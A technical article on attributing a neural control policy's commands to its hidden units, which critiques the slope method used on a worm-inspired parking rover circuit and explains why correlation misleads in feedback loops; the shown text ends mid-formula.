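# Attributing a control policy's output changes to its hidden units over a simulated run

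## What a learned controller is, and what it means for a unit to contribute

A learned controller is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands using a rule learned in training rather than written by a programmer. The rule is usually a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Some units receive the readings, some drive the motors, and the hidden units lie in between. Unit attribution means estimating how much, and in which direction, a hidden unit contributed to a command, or to a change in the command, while the machine was running. For example, an engineer might ask which hidden units made a robot turn right, and whether the same units straightened it out afterwards. Such questions are difficult because "contributed" has several meanings, which can give different answers even in a network of three units.

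### The loop between policy and environment

Researchers call the trained rule a policy. In the simplest case it maps the current observation to an action, but many policies also carry a memory from one step to the next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, describe such a recurrent policy with two equations, which in plain notation read:

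h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

a(t) = g(h(t), o(t))

Here o(t) is the observation at step t, a(t) is the action, and h(t) is the hidden state, the list of all the hidden units' activities at that step. Training sets the functions f and g, which then stay fixed. Some policies draw the action at random from a distribution that g supplies, but this changes little here. A policy needs the hidden state when a single observation leaves out something the task requires. In one task Li and colleagues studied, the agent crosses a ten-by-ten maze but observes only the three-by-three area around it, so any information about what it passed earlier has to be stored in h.

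The two equations cover only half of the system. The action moves the robot, the robot's new position produces the next observation, and that observation enters f and g at the following step, forming a closed loop. In an open-loop task, the experimenter fixes the sequence of inputs in advance, and the network's output cannot alter it. Most of what researchers know about how recurrent networks work internally comes from open-loop tasks. *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (2023) found few efforts to extend such analysis to closed-loop control.

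The loop gives a hidden unit several ways to influence behaviour. Its activity at step t can change a(t) immediately. It can also change h(t+1), and so a later action. And because a(t) moves the robot, a change in a(t) can alter the next sensor readings, which feed back into every unit downstream of the sensors. A unit's direct effect is its influence through its own connection to the output. Its total effect also includes its influence through all other routes, including those that pass through later steps.

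### A rover that parks

In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018), for example, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues trained a circuit of eleven neurons and 28 synapses to park a rover. They took the wiring from the nematode worm *C. elegans*, so the neurons keep their biological names, and let training set the strengths of the connections. In the worm, the same circuit makes the animal move forward or backward when someone taps its dish. A peer-reviewed version of the paper, *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner*, followed in 2020.

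Four sensory neurons receive the observations. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, Hasani and Grosu, 2018), an earlier account of the same task, assigns the rover's x position to PVD, its y position to PLM, its heading to ALM, and a start signal to AVM. A sensory neuron is at −70 millivolts when its reading is zero and rises linearly to −20 at the largest reading, so a reading halfway up the scale puts it at −45. Motor neurons use the same scale in reverse, to convert voltage into a command. At −45 millivolts a motor neuron commands half the maximum speed or turning rate, and at −20 or above it commands the maximum.

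The interneurons, the hidden units of this circuit, lie between the two groups. Two of them, AVA and AVB, act on the motor neurons. AVA acts on those for moving forward and turning right, and AVB acts on those for moving forward and turning left. Each neuron's electrical potential changes gradually from its previous value, so the potentials serve as the hidden state.

A run is one simulated episode, from the start signal to the final stop. The rover's run follows a fixed plan: forward, left turn, forward, right turn, forward, stop. Each of these is a phase, a part of the run with one kind of behaviour. Phases describe what the robot does, and the equations don't mark where one ends.

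### Three meanings of "contributed"

Suppose someone records a run and reports that AVA contributed to the right turn. The report could mean that AVA's activity rose and fell with the turning command. It could mean that the command was sensitive to AVA, so a slight increase in AVA's activity would have changed it. Or it could mean that the command would have been different without AVA.

A toy network shows how far these can differ. A sensor reads 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 over six steps. Three hidden units, A, B and C, each copy the reading. The output is 2A − C, and B has no connection to it. Since A and C are always equal, the output is also 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1.

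| Unit | Moves with the output? | Sensitivity of the output to the unit | Output at reading 3 with the unit silenced (normally 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | at every step | 2 | −3 |
| B | at every step | 0 | 3 |
| C | at every step | −1 | 6 |

Co-movement means that two signals change in the same direction at the same step, whatever the cause. The sensor reading changes five times in the run, three times up and twice down, and each time all three units change in the same direction as the output. We therefore can't determine from a recording of this run which units contribute to the output, because the recording fits the rule that the output equals B as well as it fits the true rule, 2A − C.

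Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes as one hidden unit's activity changes and the others stay fixed. It is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that unit's activity. For the toy network, we can read it from the formula, and it distinguishes the unit that raises the output from the idle unit and the one that lowers the output.

An experimenter measures a unit's removal effect by setting its activity to zero and comparing the resulting output with the normal one. When the reading is 3, silencing A leaves an output of 0 − 3 = −3, and silencing C leaves 6, twice the normal value.

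Unit C is most active when the output is highest, yet it pushes the output down. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that a highly active unit in an image classifier can also inhibit the network's output, and that you can't tell this from its activity alone. They distinguish a unit's receptive field, the inputs that make it active, from its projective field, its effect on what comes after it. A, B and C have the same receptive field but different projective fields. Melander and colleagues add that the sign of a contribution is its net effect on the output, which need not match the sign of any single connection. For example, a unit that inhibits an inhibitor pushes the output up.

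In the toy network, the effect of removing a unit is its sensitivity times its activity, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 for A and −1 × 3 = −3 for C. When the sensor reads zero, removing any unit has no effect, although the sensitivities are still 2, 0 and −1. This relation depends on the network being linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) likewise found that the methods it compared are equivalent on models that behave linearly.

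Real networks have flat regions, where the output's sensitivity to a unit is zero even though removing the unit could change the output. A standard counterexample comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives it with numbers. If the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x) and x is 2, the output equals 1 and the sensitivity is zero, because the curve is level there. Setting x to zero drops the output to 0. Both works treat x as an input, but the arithmetic is the same for a hidden unit. The rover's motor neurons have a flat region too, because their command stops rising above −20 millivolts. If an interneuron holds a motor neuron far above that level, small changes in the interneuron don't affect the command, but removing it might stop the turn.

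The size of the disagreement in a trained network has to be measured. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) removed filters, which are groups of units, from an image classifier one at a time, recorded how far the score of the predicted label fell, and correlated the drop with several measures of importance. Activity alone had a correlation of 0.07 with the drop, while activity multiplied by sensitivity had a correlation of 0.92. The 0.92 somewhat overstates how well the method works, as the paper acknowledges, because removing one filter at a time is close to taking a slope over a large step. The 0.07 is more informative. It concerns how active a filter is, not whether it moves with the output, but it still warns against inferring influence from activity.

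Which of the three meanings is appropriate depends on the question. Sensitivities are useful for predicting the effect of a slight adjustment to a connection, while a removal effect shows how the behaviour depended on a unit. Anyone measuring a removal effect has to specify what replaces the unit's value, because the choice affects the result. At reading 3, replacing A with its average over the run, 1.5, gives an output of 0, whereas silencing it completely gave −3.

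### Why the question is harder, and more pressing, for controllers

The toy network is given its sensor readings, but a robot's readings depend on how it moves. If A is silenced, the output at the fourth step is −3 instead of 3, so the robot moves the wrong way and its next reading is probably not 2. From that step on, the experimenter is comparing two different runs. The effect of a brief disturbance may also fade. When Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state or the surroundings of their trained agents, the hidden state left its usual cycle for a while and then returned to it, so a removal effect measured one step later could differ greatly from one measured fifty steps later. They also observe that attribution methods mostly explain single actions and reveal little about strategies that extend over many steps.

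A unit's role can also change during a run. Lechner and colleagues describe the interneuron AVD as more active during the rover's right turns and less active during its left turns. Hasani and colleagues list two interneurons, DVA and AVB, whose relation to the right-turn motor neuron switches between positive and negative during the run. A single score for the whole run can hide these changes. If a unit adds 2 to the turning command throughout the left turn and subtracts 2 throughout a right turn of the same length, its average contribution is zero, the same as that of unit B, which isn't connected to anything. An attribution for a controller therefore has to specify the phase of the run it applies to.

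People act on these attributions. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) records the activity of every hidden unit in a trained agent alongside quantities such as its velocity and turning rate, and looks for a unit that matches each quantity, so that a person can steer the agent through that unit. Lechner and colleagues present the activity of their circuits as auditable. An engineer who audited the toy network by co-movement and wanted to lower its output would find three units that look equally good to silence. Silencing one would lower the output, silencing another would have no effect, and silencing the third would double the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, propose measuring the practical value of an explanation directly, as the probability that people fix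 an error when they have the explanation minus the probability that they fix it without.

### Faithfulness

The co-movement account lacks what is usually called faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language software, but the distinction applies equally well to controllers, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the causes that produce the network's output. "AVA is active in right turns, and AVA connects to the right-turn motor neuron" is a very plausible account of the rover, but examining the account alone can't show whether it is faithful.

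Two of their recommendations are especially relevant to small circuits. The first is to verify any claim that a model is inherently interpretable, including the claim made for worm-inspired controllers. The second is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to know for which tasks and inputs the explanation holds well enough. For a controller, it is also useful to know in which phases it does.

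*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition, in which an attribution is faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance, and must meet two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of the interventions within the tolerance. The toy network's sensitivities meet this condition at reading 3. Silencing A lowers A's activity by 3, so a sensitivity of 2 predicts that the output will fall by 6, and it falls from 3 to −3. The predictions for B and C are also exact. An account in which all three units raise the output predicts that silencing any of them will lower it, which is true only of A.

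The other condition, validity, is hard to meet because it requires training to have covered the disturbed states that the interventions produce. During the toy run A and C are always equal, so silencing A creates a combination, 0 and 3, that never occurs in normal operation. A controller trained in the ordinary way has seen few or no such states, and its responses to them may reveal little about how it normally works. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about removal experiments, but not to abandon them.

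Barez and colleagues split causal contribution into necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of performance lost when a component's activity is replaced with reference values, and sufficiency is the share that remains when the activity of every other component is replaced instead. A component can be necessary without being sufficient. Unit A is necessary for the toy output, but at reading 3 A alone gives 6, and it takes A and C together to give 3.

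Evidence about contributions comes from recordings of activity during a run, the network's equations, and experiments that remove units or replace their activity. Some of these experiments average a unit's effect over many combinations of the other units, as Shapley values do. Recordings are the easiest to obtain, and the rover study used them alone to sort its neurons into positive, negative and switching contributors.

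## Reading contributions from recorded activity: the slope method

A simple way to look for a unit's contribution is to record a run and compare the unit's activity with the motor neuron's. Hasani and colleagues turned this comparison into a fixed procedure and applied it to the parking rover. We call it the slope method because it classifies each neuron by the slopes on a plot of its potential against the motor neuron's. It needs only the recording. However, its decision rule contradicts itself as printed, and even a corrected rule would detect only whether the two potentials change together.

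### The circuit and how it learned to park

The rover uses a worm circuit that biologists call the tap-withdrawal circuit. In the worm, PLM and PVD respond to touch towards the back of the body, and ALM and AVM respond to touch towards the front. Their signals reach the command neurons AVA and AVB, which compete. According to Lechner and colleagues, the worm escapes forwards if AVB is more active than AVA, and otherwise backs away.

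The circuit has four sensory neurons, five interneurons (AVD, PVC, DVA, AVA and AVB) and two motor neurons. Hasani and colleagues report that about 40% of the 28 synapses run from sensory neurons to interneurons, and 53% connect interneurons to one another, often in loops. The remaining two synapses (7%) run from the command neurons to the motor neurons.

A chemical synapse acts in one direction and either excites or inhibits its target. An electrical synapse lets current flow both ways, which pulls the two neurons' potentials towards each other. Their potentials therefore tend to change together, and a recording can't show which neuron is leading. A membrane equation adds up all the currents entering a neuron to give the change in its potential.

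In the parking task, each of the rover's four readings has its own sensory neuron, whereas in other tasks two sensory neurons share a reading, one for positive values and one for negative values. One neuron per reading is enough for parking because the rover measures its position from where it started, which keeps all its readings positive. The parking circuit has three motor neurons: FWD for forward motion, LFT for left turns and RGT for right turns. LFT and RGT push the turning command in opposite directions, and the rover adds their contributions. If both are at −45 millivolts, they cancel and the rover doesn't turn.

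Training adjusted the strengths of the synapses, the steepness of their responses, and the electrical properties of each neuron, such as its resting potential. It left the wiring and the sign of each synapse unchanged. The team used random search, which adds random noise to the parameters, runs the rover with the altered circuit, and keeps the alteration if the score improves. The algorithm increases the noise after a success and reduces it after a failure. If many attempts in a row fail, it scores the current circuit again in case the earlier score was lucky.

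The rover lost points in proportion to its distance from each of a series of checkpoints along the parking path, measured at that checkpoint's deadline. The simulation had no randomness, so one run was enough to score a circuit. The team's *Supplementary Material* gives limits of 320 steps per run and 20,000 search iterations, although the learning curve levelled off in fewer than 5,000. All twelve circuits in the team's ensemble learned to park. The team then put a trained circuit on a real robot, a Pioneer AT-3, and published a video of it parking.

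The score depended only on where the rover was at each deadline. Nothing in training assigned a particular function to AVD or PVC, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each neuron does.

### Reading the roles by eye

In March 2018, Lechner and colleagues read neurons' contributions from plots of their potentials. In a task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, they saw two opposing groups. AVM, AVD, AVA and the backward motor neuron REV stopped the pendulum from falling to the left, while PLM, PVC, AVB and FWD stopped it from falling to the right. DVA seemed to link the two groups.

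In their account of the parking run, AVM receives the start signal, and AVB then drives the rover forwards and to the left. Later, AVA drives it forwards and to the right. PVC and DVA combine signals from the sensors and the rest of the network into an input for AVB.

This description is sensible, but it depends on the reader's judgement. The plots also make neurons hard to compare, because the team rescaled each neuron's potential so that its resting value was 0, its maximum was 1 and its minimum was −1. A neuron that varies by 2 millivolts can therefore look as active as one that varies by 40. Two people could reasonably disagree about which neurons mattered, and the slope method provides a rule for settling this, which the paper did not.

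### The steps of the method

The procedure compares two neurons at a time, usually a motor neuron with a sensory neuron or an interneuron. The definition also allows comparisons between two interneurons.

The slope method starts with a plot of one neuron's potential against the other's, with one point for each time step. The team calls this plot a "cross-correlation space". In signal processing, cross-correlation usually means comparing two signals at a range of delays, but the slope method always compares the two neurons at the same time step.

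Next, take the slope of the line between each point and the next one. A run with T points has T − 1 slopes. A slope is positive if both neurons rose or both fell, and negative if one rose while the other fell. Convert each slope s to an angle, arctan(s), which lies between −π/2 and π/2, or −90 and 90 degrees. This puts even very steep slopes on a limited scale. Here is a small invented example, with the motor neuron on the vertical axis:

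| Time points | Change in unit (mV) | Change in motor neuron (mV) | Slope | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | +5 | +2 | 0.4 | 22° |
| 2 to 3 | +5 | +8 | 1.6 | 58° |
| 3 to 4 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 27° |
| 4 to 5 | +2 | −2 | −1 | −45° |

Finally, sort the angles into a histogram and compare its two halves. Let P be the number of positive angles and N the number of negative ones. In the example P is 3 and N is 1. The printed rule is:

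- the unit's contribution is positive if P > N/2
- the unit's contribution is negative if N > P/2
- otherwise, the unit contributes "in phases", meaning that it sometimes moves with the motor neuron and sometimes against it

The example unit is positive, because 3 is more than 1/2 and 1 is not more than 3/2.

The paper defines the method using slopes between consecutive points, but the *Supplementary Material* describes slopes between all pairs of points. The histograms suggest that the team used consecutive points. A full pendulum run has 1,000 steps, which would give 999 consecutive slopes but 499,500 pairs, and the counts on the histograms' axes go up to only about 1,000.

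### The labels for the right turn

Hasani and colleagues applied the method to RGT in a parking run. They labelled AVM, AVD and AVA as positive contributors and PVD, PLM and PVC as antagonistic, their term for negative. They described DVA and AVB as switching between positive and negative. The table compares these labels with the roles read by eye in the March 2018 paper. The comparison is loose because the recordings in the two papers may come from different trained circuits.

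| Neuron | Place in the circuit | Role read by eye | Slope label for RGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVM | start signal | sets off forward motion and the left turn | positive |
| AVD | interneuron | higher in right turns, lower in left turns | positive |
| AVA | command neuron for right and forward | drives the right turn | positive |
| PVD | x position | none given | antagonistic |
| PLM | y position | none given | antagonistic |
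| PVC | interneuron | prepares input for AVB | antagonistic |
| DVA | interneuron | prepares input for AVB | switching |
| AVB | command neuron for left and forward | drives the left turn | switching |
| ALM | heading | none given | none given |

The label for AVA fits the wiring, since AVA connects to RGT. This is encouraging but not strong evidence for the method, because the wiring diagram shows only that a connection exists, and training could set a synapse's strength anywhere from 0 to 3 siemens. We would need the strength this circuit learned to know how much AVA affected RGT.

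The wiring also limits what the other labels can mean. Only command neurons connect to motor neurons, and AVA is the command neuron for RGT. Within the circuit, AVD, PVC and the sensory neurons can therefore influence RGT only through AVA, so their direct effect on it is zero. If their labels describe any influence, it is part of their total effect, which the method can't distinguish from co-movement.

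AVM carries the start signal, which sets off a left turn in the March 2018 account, yet the slope method classifies AVM as a positive contributor to the right-turn neuron, RGT. AVM might influence RGT by a longer route, or the two might simply have risen and fallen together. We can't tell which from the histogram. The heading sensor, ALM, seems the most relevant input to a turn, but the team published its histogram without a label.

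The rover's turning command combines RGT with LFT, so a neuron can turn the rover right by suppressing LFT without affecting RGT. A label for RGT therefore doesn't fully describe a neuron's effect on turning right. Anyone who wants to explain the turn should apply the method to the combined command, or at least to both RGT and LFT.

A second parking experiment shows that a neuron can be active during a turn without driving the turn. The team rewired the outputs so that AVA drove right turns and backward motion, while AVB drove left turns and forward motion. The circuit then had to use both command neurons to move forwards while turning right. AVB would be active in such a turn because it supplies the forward motion. A recording might well suggest that AVB contributed to turning right, even though its only connection to a turning neuron is to LFT, the left-turn neuron.

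Hasani and colleagues also looked for contributions in the neurons' time constants. A time constant is roughly how long a neuron takes to respond to a change in its input, and in this circuit it varies during the run. They observe that the time constants of PVC and AVA varied much more than those of the other neurons, and they connect this with the two neurons' ability to switch between phases. Measured in seconds, the ranges in the *Supplementary Material* support the observation, with AVA's time constant going from 0.12 to 0.56 seconds and PVC's from 0.013 to 0.37. As a ratio, however, AVA's varied slightly less than AVD's (4.7 times against 4.9). In either case, a neuron's time constant varies because the signals reaching it vary, so the variation doesn't show what the neuron does to RGT.

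### Why the printed rule fails

The printed rule can label a unit both positive and negative. Suppose a unit's activity rises steadily while the output goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. The activity and output move in the same direction for three steps and in opposite directions for two, so P is 3 and N is 2. The rule labels the unit positive because P is more than half of N, and negative because N is more than half of P. This happens whenever neither count is at least twice the other.

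The "in phases" label has the opposite problem, because almost no unit can get it. A unit gets this label only if it fails both of the other tests, which means P is at most half of N and N is at most half of P. P is then at most a quarter of itself, so P must be zero, and so must N. The label therefore applies only to units that never moved at the same step as the motor neuron.

DVA and AVB almost certainly don't meet that condition, since their potentials and RGT's all changed during the run. The printed rule therefore can't explain why the team described them as switching. The *Supplementary Material* repeats the comparison with half of the opposite count, and Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), prints the same definition, so the problem isn't a misprint in one version. Readers could check the team's released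 experiment code for the rule, if any, that produced the labels.

A simple repair is to require a factor of two:

- positive if P is at least 2N
- negative if N is at least 2P
- in phases if neither is true
- no label if P and N are both zero

This is a repair, not something the team published. It is a fairly natural one, because it keeps every label that the printed rule assigns without contradiction, and it moves the units with two labels into the "in phases" class. For a run with five slopes, the two rules compare as follows:

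| P | N | Printed rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | positive | positive |
| 4 | 1 | positive | positive |
| 3 | 2 | positive and negative | in phases |
| 2 | 3 | positive and negative | in phases |
| 1 | 4 | negative | negative |
| 0 | 5 | negative | negative |

The team might instead have meant "half" to refer to half of all the slopes, in which case the larger count would determine the label. That rule is consistent, but a unit would then be "in phases" only if P and N were exactly equal, which is unlikely to happen for two neurons in the same run. The factor of two is also somewhat arbitrary. A factor of 1.5 or 3 would work the same way but label some units differently, so it's better to publish P and N than the label alone.

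The classification also depends on whether the rule compares consecutive points or all pairs. With consecutive points, the steadily rising unit has counts of 3 and 2, so the repaired rule classifies it as "in phases". Its six points form fifteen pairs. The output is higher at the later point in nine of these pairs, lower in four, and the same in two. Since 9 is more than twice 4, the same rule applied to all pairs classifies the unit as positive.

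The method also needs a rule for steps at which one of the neurons stays still. In the *Supplementary Material*, the team treats horizontal and vertical lines on the plot as signs that two neurons are independent. Horizontal lines have an angle of zero, so they don't affect P or N. But vertical lines have an angle of 90 or −90 degrees, and the printed rule counts them. If a sensory neuron is on the horizontal axis and stays still while RGT rises, the step would add to P. This could easily happen, because a sensory neuron stays at −20 millivolts once its reading passes the top of the scale. The obvious solution is to leave out any step at which either neuron is still.

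### What the method assumes

Even with a consistent rule, the step from "moved with RGT" to "contributed to RGT" rests on several assumptions.

The method assumes that a neuron's influence appears at the same step as the change in its activity. But RGT takes time to respond. Suppose AVA has been rising and begins to fall. If RGT hasn't yet caught up with AVA's earlier rise, it will keep rising for a while. AVA is driving RGT throughout, but the method counts AVA's contribution at these steps as negative.

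We can estimate when this becomes serious. Imagine that a driving neuron rises and falls smoothly with a period of T seconds, and that the motor neuron follows it with a time constant of τ seconds. For a simple linear follower, the motor neuron lags by an angle φ, where

tan φ = 2πτ/T

and the two neurons move in opposite directions for a fraction φ/180° of the time. If the lag is 60 degrees, they move in opposite directions for a third of the time, so P is exactly twice N. Any longer lag turns a positive label into "in phases" under the repaired rule. This happens when T is less than about 3.6τ.

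The *Supplementary Material* gives RGT a time constant of 0.61 to 0.72 seconds during parking, so the label would fail for a driver with a period shorter than about 2.2 to 2.6 seconds. FWD has a time constant of about 4.05 seconds, so its limit would be nearly 15 seconds. These figures are rough because the real neurons aren't linear, but they suggest that the method is less reliable for forward motion than for right turns.

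Because of lag, a circle on the plot can also mean that one neuron drives the other with a delay, although the team takes it to mean that the two have no correlation. When a fast oscillation drives a slow neuron, the lag approaches a quarter of a cycle and the plot approaches an ellipse with no tilt, which becomes a circle if we scale both neurons' activity to the same range. An analyst can check for this by comparing the unit's changes with the motor neuron's changes a few steps later. The delay used should come from the circuit's time constants, because trying many delays and keeping the best one will make unrelated neurons look connected.

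The method also assumes that nothing else drives both neurons. In the toy network, where all three units copy one sensor, the slope method gives each unit P = 5 and N = 0. It therefore labels all three as positive, even though B is unconnected and C lowers the output. The same mistake can arise in many places in the rover's circuit, because its interneurons share inputs from four sensors. It can also arise from feedback through the rover's movement, because RGT affects the position and heading that the sensors later measure.

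The method also assumes that one run is representative. The parking run contains one left turn followed by one right turn, so any signal that happens to rise as the right turn begins and fall as it ends will look like a contributor. The histogram may contain hundreds of slopes, which makes the evidence seem stronger than it is, because neighbouring steps are not independent. If RGT rises smoothly for fifty steps and then falls smoothly for fifty, those hundred steps contain only two events for a signal to match.

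More runs would help, especially runs that start in different positions or include several right turns. Labels for more circuits would help too, since the team had twelve that could park but reported labels for only one. If AVD were positive in all twelve, that would suggest that the wiring gives it a stable role. If its label varied, the role would be specific to one solution that random search had found.

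### Direction without magnitude

The rule uses only the sign of each slope, so a neuron that moves by a hundredth of a millivolt at every step can receive the same label as one that moves by several millivolts. Converting slopes to angles doesn't change the label, because arctan preserves sign. The rule therefore doesn't compute the magnitude of a neuron's contribution, although Hasani and colleagues present the technique as doing so.

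The slope sizes in the full histogram don't measure how much each unit contributes. If the motor neuron is on the vertical axis, the slope is its change divided by the unit's change. A unit that barely changes while RGT changes a lot will have a steep slope, even though the unit may have nothing to do with the change in RGT. Swapping the axes would make that slope shallow, so the size of a slope depends partly on the choice of axes.

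Counting steps in this way also gives small drifts as much weight as large swings. Suppose the right turn takes 60 steps of a 300-step run, and a unit moves against RGT at every step of the turn. During the other 240 steps, the rover hardly turns and RGT drifts slightly, with the unit moving in the same direction as RGT. P is 240 and N is 60, so both the printed rule and the repaired one would label this unit a positive contributor to the right-turn neuron, even though it moved against that neuron throughout the turn.

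One could reduce this problem by multiplying the two neurons' changes at each step and adding up the products, so that steps where both change a lot count for more. This would better measure how strongly the neurons moved together, but it still wouldn't measure how much one affected the other.

### Calculating labels for each phase

By definition, a unit in the "in phases" class contributes in "determinable distinct periods" of the run. A histogram of the whole run can't identify these periods because it discards the time at which each slope occurred. In the *Supplementary Material*, the team plots pairs of neurons against each other and uses colour, from dark blue to yellow, to show time. A reader can follow the colours to see roughly when the slope changed direction, but this means reading the plots by eye again.

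A better solution is to divide the run into phases before counting. For phase k, let P(k) be the number of steps at which the unit and the motor neuron moved in the same direction, and let N(k) be the number at which they moved in opposite directions. Then apply the repaired rule to each phase. Here is an invented unit in a run with the rover's five moving phases:

| Phase | P | N | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
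| Forward | 40 | 10 | positive |
| Left turn | 5 | 45 | negative |
| Forward | 30 | 20 | in phases |
| Right turn | 45 | 5 | positive |
| Forward | 20 | 30 | in phases |
| Whole run | 140 | 110 | in phases |

The label for the whole run shows only that the unit's relation to RGT was mixed. The separate counts are much more useful to an engineer because they show that the unit moved with RGT in the right turn and against it in the left turn.

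The analyst should define the phases from the rover's behaviour, for example from its path or the checkpoints, before looking at the unit. A new phase should not start whenever RGT changes direction, because a unit that rises throughout the run would then be positive in every phase in which RGT rises and negative in every phase in which RGT falls. The unit would seem to switch roles even though it did the same thing throughout. It also makes sense to leave out a few steps at each boundary, because a slow motor neuron will still be responding to the previous phase.

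Dividing the run leaves fewer steps in each phase, and perhaps only one rise and one fall of the motor neuron, so repeated runs become more important. If a unit is positive in 19 of 20 right turns from different starting positions, its co-movement with RGT is at least a regular feature of the policy.

### Whether the labels predict what the neurons do

In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Hasani and colleagues describe the circuit's dynamics as "fully interpretable at the cell-level". The slope labels don't justify that claim. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a lesion test, which would silence a neuron or replace its activity to see whether RGT responded as the label suggests. Hasani does remove units (ablation) elsewhere in his thesis, but for a different method of analysis and a different kind of recurrent network.

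Such a test could check predictions based on the labels. If AVD raises RGT, holding AVD at its resting potential during the right turn should lower RGT. Doing the same to PVC should raise RGT, provided PVC is above its resting potential at the time. The labels for DVA and AVB give no clear prediction until someone works out in which phases they are positive.

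## Why units and outputs that move together can mislead in a feedback loop

Most of the slope method's weaknesses would arise in any network, but a controller adds another because its actions change the readings it responds to. A controller that works well keeps its error small, so the signal that drives its output may hardly vary while the output changes with something the controller doesn't sense.

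### A cause with no correlation

Consider a camera on a motorised mount on a rocking boat. The boat tilts by an angle d, the disturbance. The motor tilts the camera relative to the boat by an angle o, the output. The camera's tilt relative to the horizon is the sum of the two, p, which the controller tries to keep at zero. Its only sensor measures p, and the motor turns against the error at a speed proportional to it:

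do/dt = −k p

p = o + d

The constant k, called the gain, sets how strongly the motor responds. Suppose the boat rocks smoothly, so that d = sin(wt), where w is the angular frequency. Once the effects of switching on have died away, the solution is

o = −(k/S) sin(wt − φ)

p = (w/S) cos(wt − φ)

where S = √(k² + w²) and tan φ = w/k. To check it, differentiate o, which gives −k times p, and subtract o from p, which gives sin(wt).

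The output follows a sine and the error follows a cosine, so they are a quarter of a cycle apart. Their product averages to zero over a whole cycle, so the correlation between p and o is zero for every gain and frequency, even though p is the only thing that moves the motor.

The output and the boat's tilt are both sine waves, one of them upside down and delayed by φ. Their correlation is therefore −cos φ, or −k/√(k² + w²). With k = 10 and w = 1, the three correlations are:

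| Pair | Link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| error p and output o | p drives o directly | 0 |
| disturbance d and output o | d affects o only through p | −0.995 |
| disturbance d and error p | d adds to p directly | 0.0995 |

A higher gain keeps the camera steadier but also brings the correlation between d and o closer to −1, so the recording becomes more misleading as the controller improves.

The slope method also fails. p and o move in the same direction for half of each cycle and in opposite directions for the other half, so P equals N. The repaired rule then labels p, the sole cause of the output, "in phases", meaning that its contribution switches between positive and negative. The boat's tilt moves in the opposite direction to the output for 97% of the cycle, so it gets a clear negative label. That label is right about the total effect, since tilting the boat makes the motor turn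 the other way. But a spare tilt sensor on the deck would get the same label even though it isn't connected to the motor.

The result doesn't depend on smooth rocking. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated the same controller with a gain of 100 and a disturbance that varied randomly over about a second. In a run of 1,000 seconds, the output's correlation was 0.002 with the error and −0.999 with the disturbance. He also proved that if a smoothly varying signal ends an interval at the value where it began, its correlation with its own rate of change over that interval is exactly zero. The error is proportional to the output's rate of change, so this proof applies to the camera mount whenever the output returns to its starting value.

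The parking rover has a similar pair: its heading, which the sensory neuron ALM encodes, and its turning rate, which is the rate at which the heading changes. If the right turn undoes the left turn, the heading ends where it began, and its correlation with the turning rate over the run is zero regardless of how the circuit uses ALM's signal.

Kennaway also let the target vary, as it does for a robot that has to reach a series of checkpoints. The output then had a correlation of about 0.7, positive or negative, with the target, the disturbance and the sensed quantity. But its correlation with the error, the only quantity it responded to directly, was −0.002.

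Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, argue that a correlation between two brain regions is weak but useful evidence about causation. It leaves open whether the influence is direct, which way it runs, and whether other regions drive both, but it makes some causal arrangements more likely than others. Their argument is reasonable when causes usually produce correlations. Statisticians call that assumption "faithfulness", in a different sense from the faithfulness of an explanation, and Kennaway argues that controllers systematically violate it. A near-zero correlation between a sensory neuron and a motor neuron therefore can't rule out the sensory neuron as a cause of the motor neuron's activity.

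An experimenter can help identify what a policy controls by disturbing the environment. If a push should change some quantity but the quantity barely moves, a controller is probably holding it steady, and whatever changes to oppose the push is a candidate for the controller's output. This test does not show which hidden units are responsible for the control.

### Chance matches between slow signals

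Two signals can also move together without any connection between them. In 2021, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes the study as a satirical demonstration of what happens when researchers treat successive measurements of slowly changing signals as independent. The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926.

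The extreme case is a random walk, a signal that repeatedly takes a random step up or down from its current value. Correlations between unrelated random walks vary widely and are often large, as *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) explains. Longer recordings don't bring them to zero. Distance correlation, a measure that can detect curved relationships, has the same problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) proves that it settles on a random value between 0 and 1 instead of on zero.

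The rover's neurons are less extreme, because their potentials leak back towards a resting value. For unrelated signals that keep returning to an average, the correlation does centre on zero, and longer recordings reduce the scatter. But they reduce it slowly. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, describe how similarity between neighbouring samples lowers the effective number of samples. A standard approximation for two unrelated signals is

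effective samples = n (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

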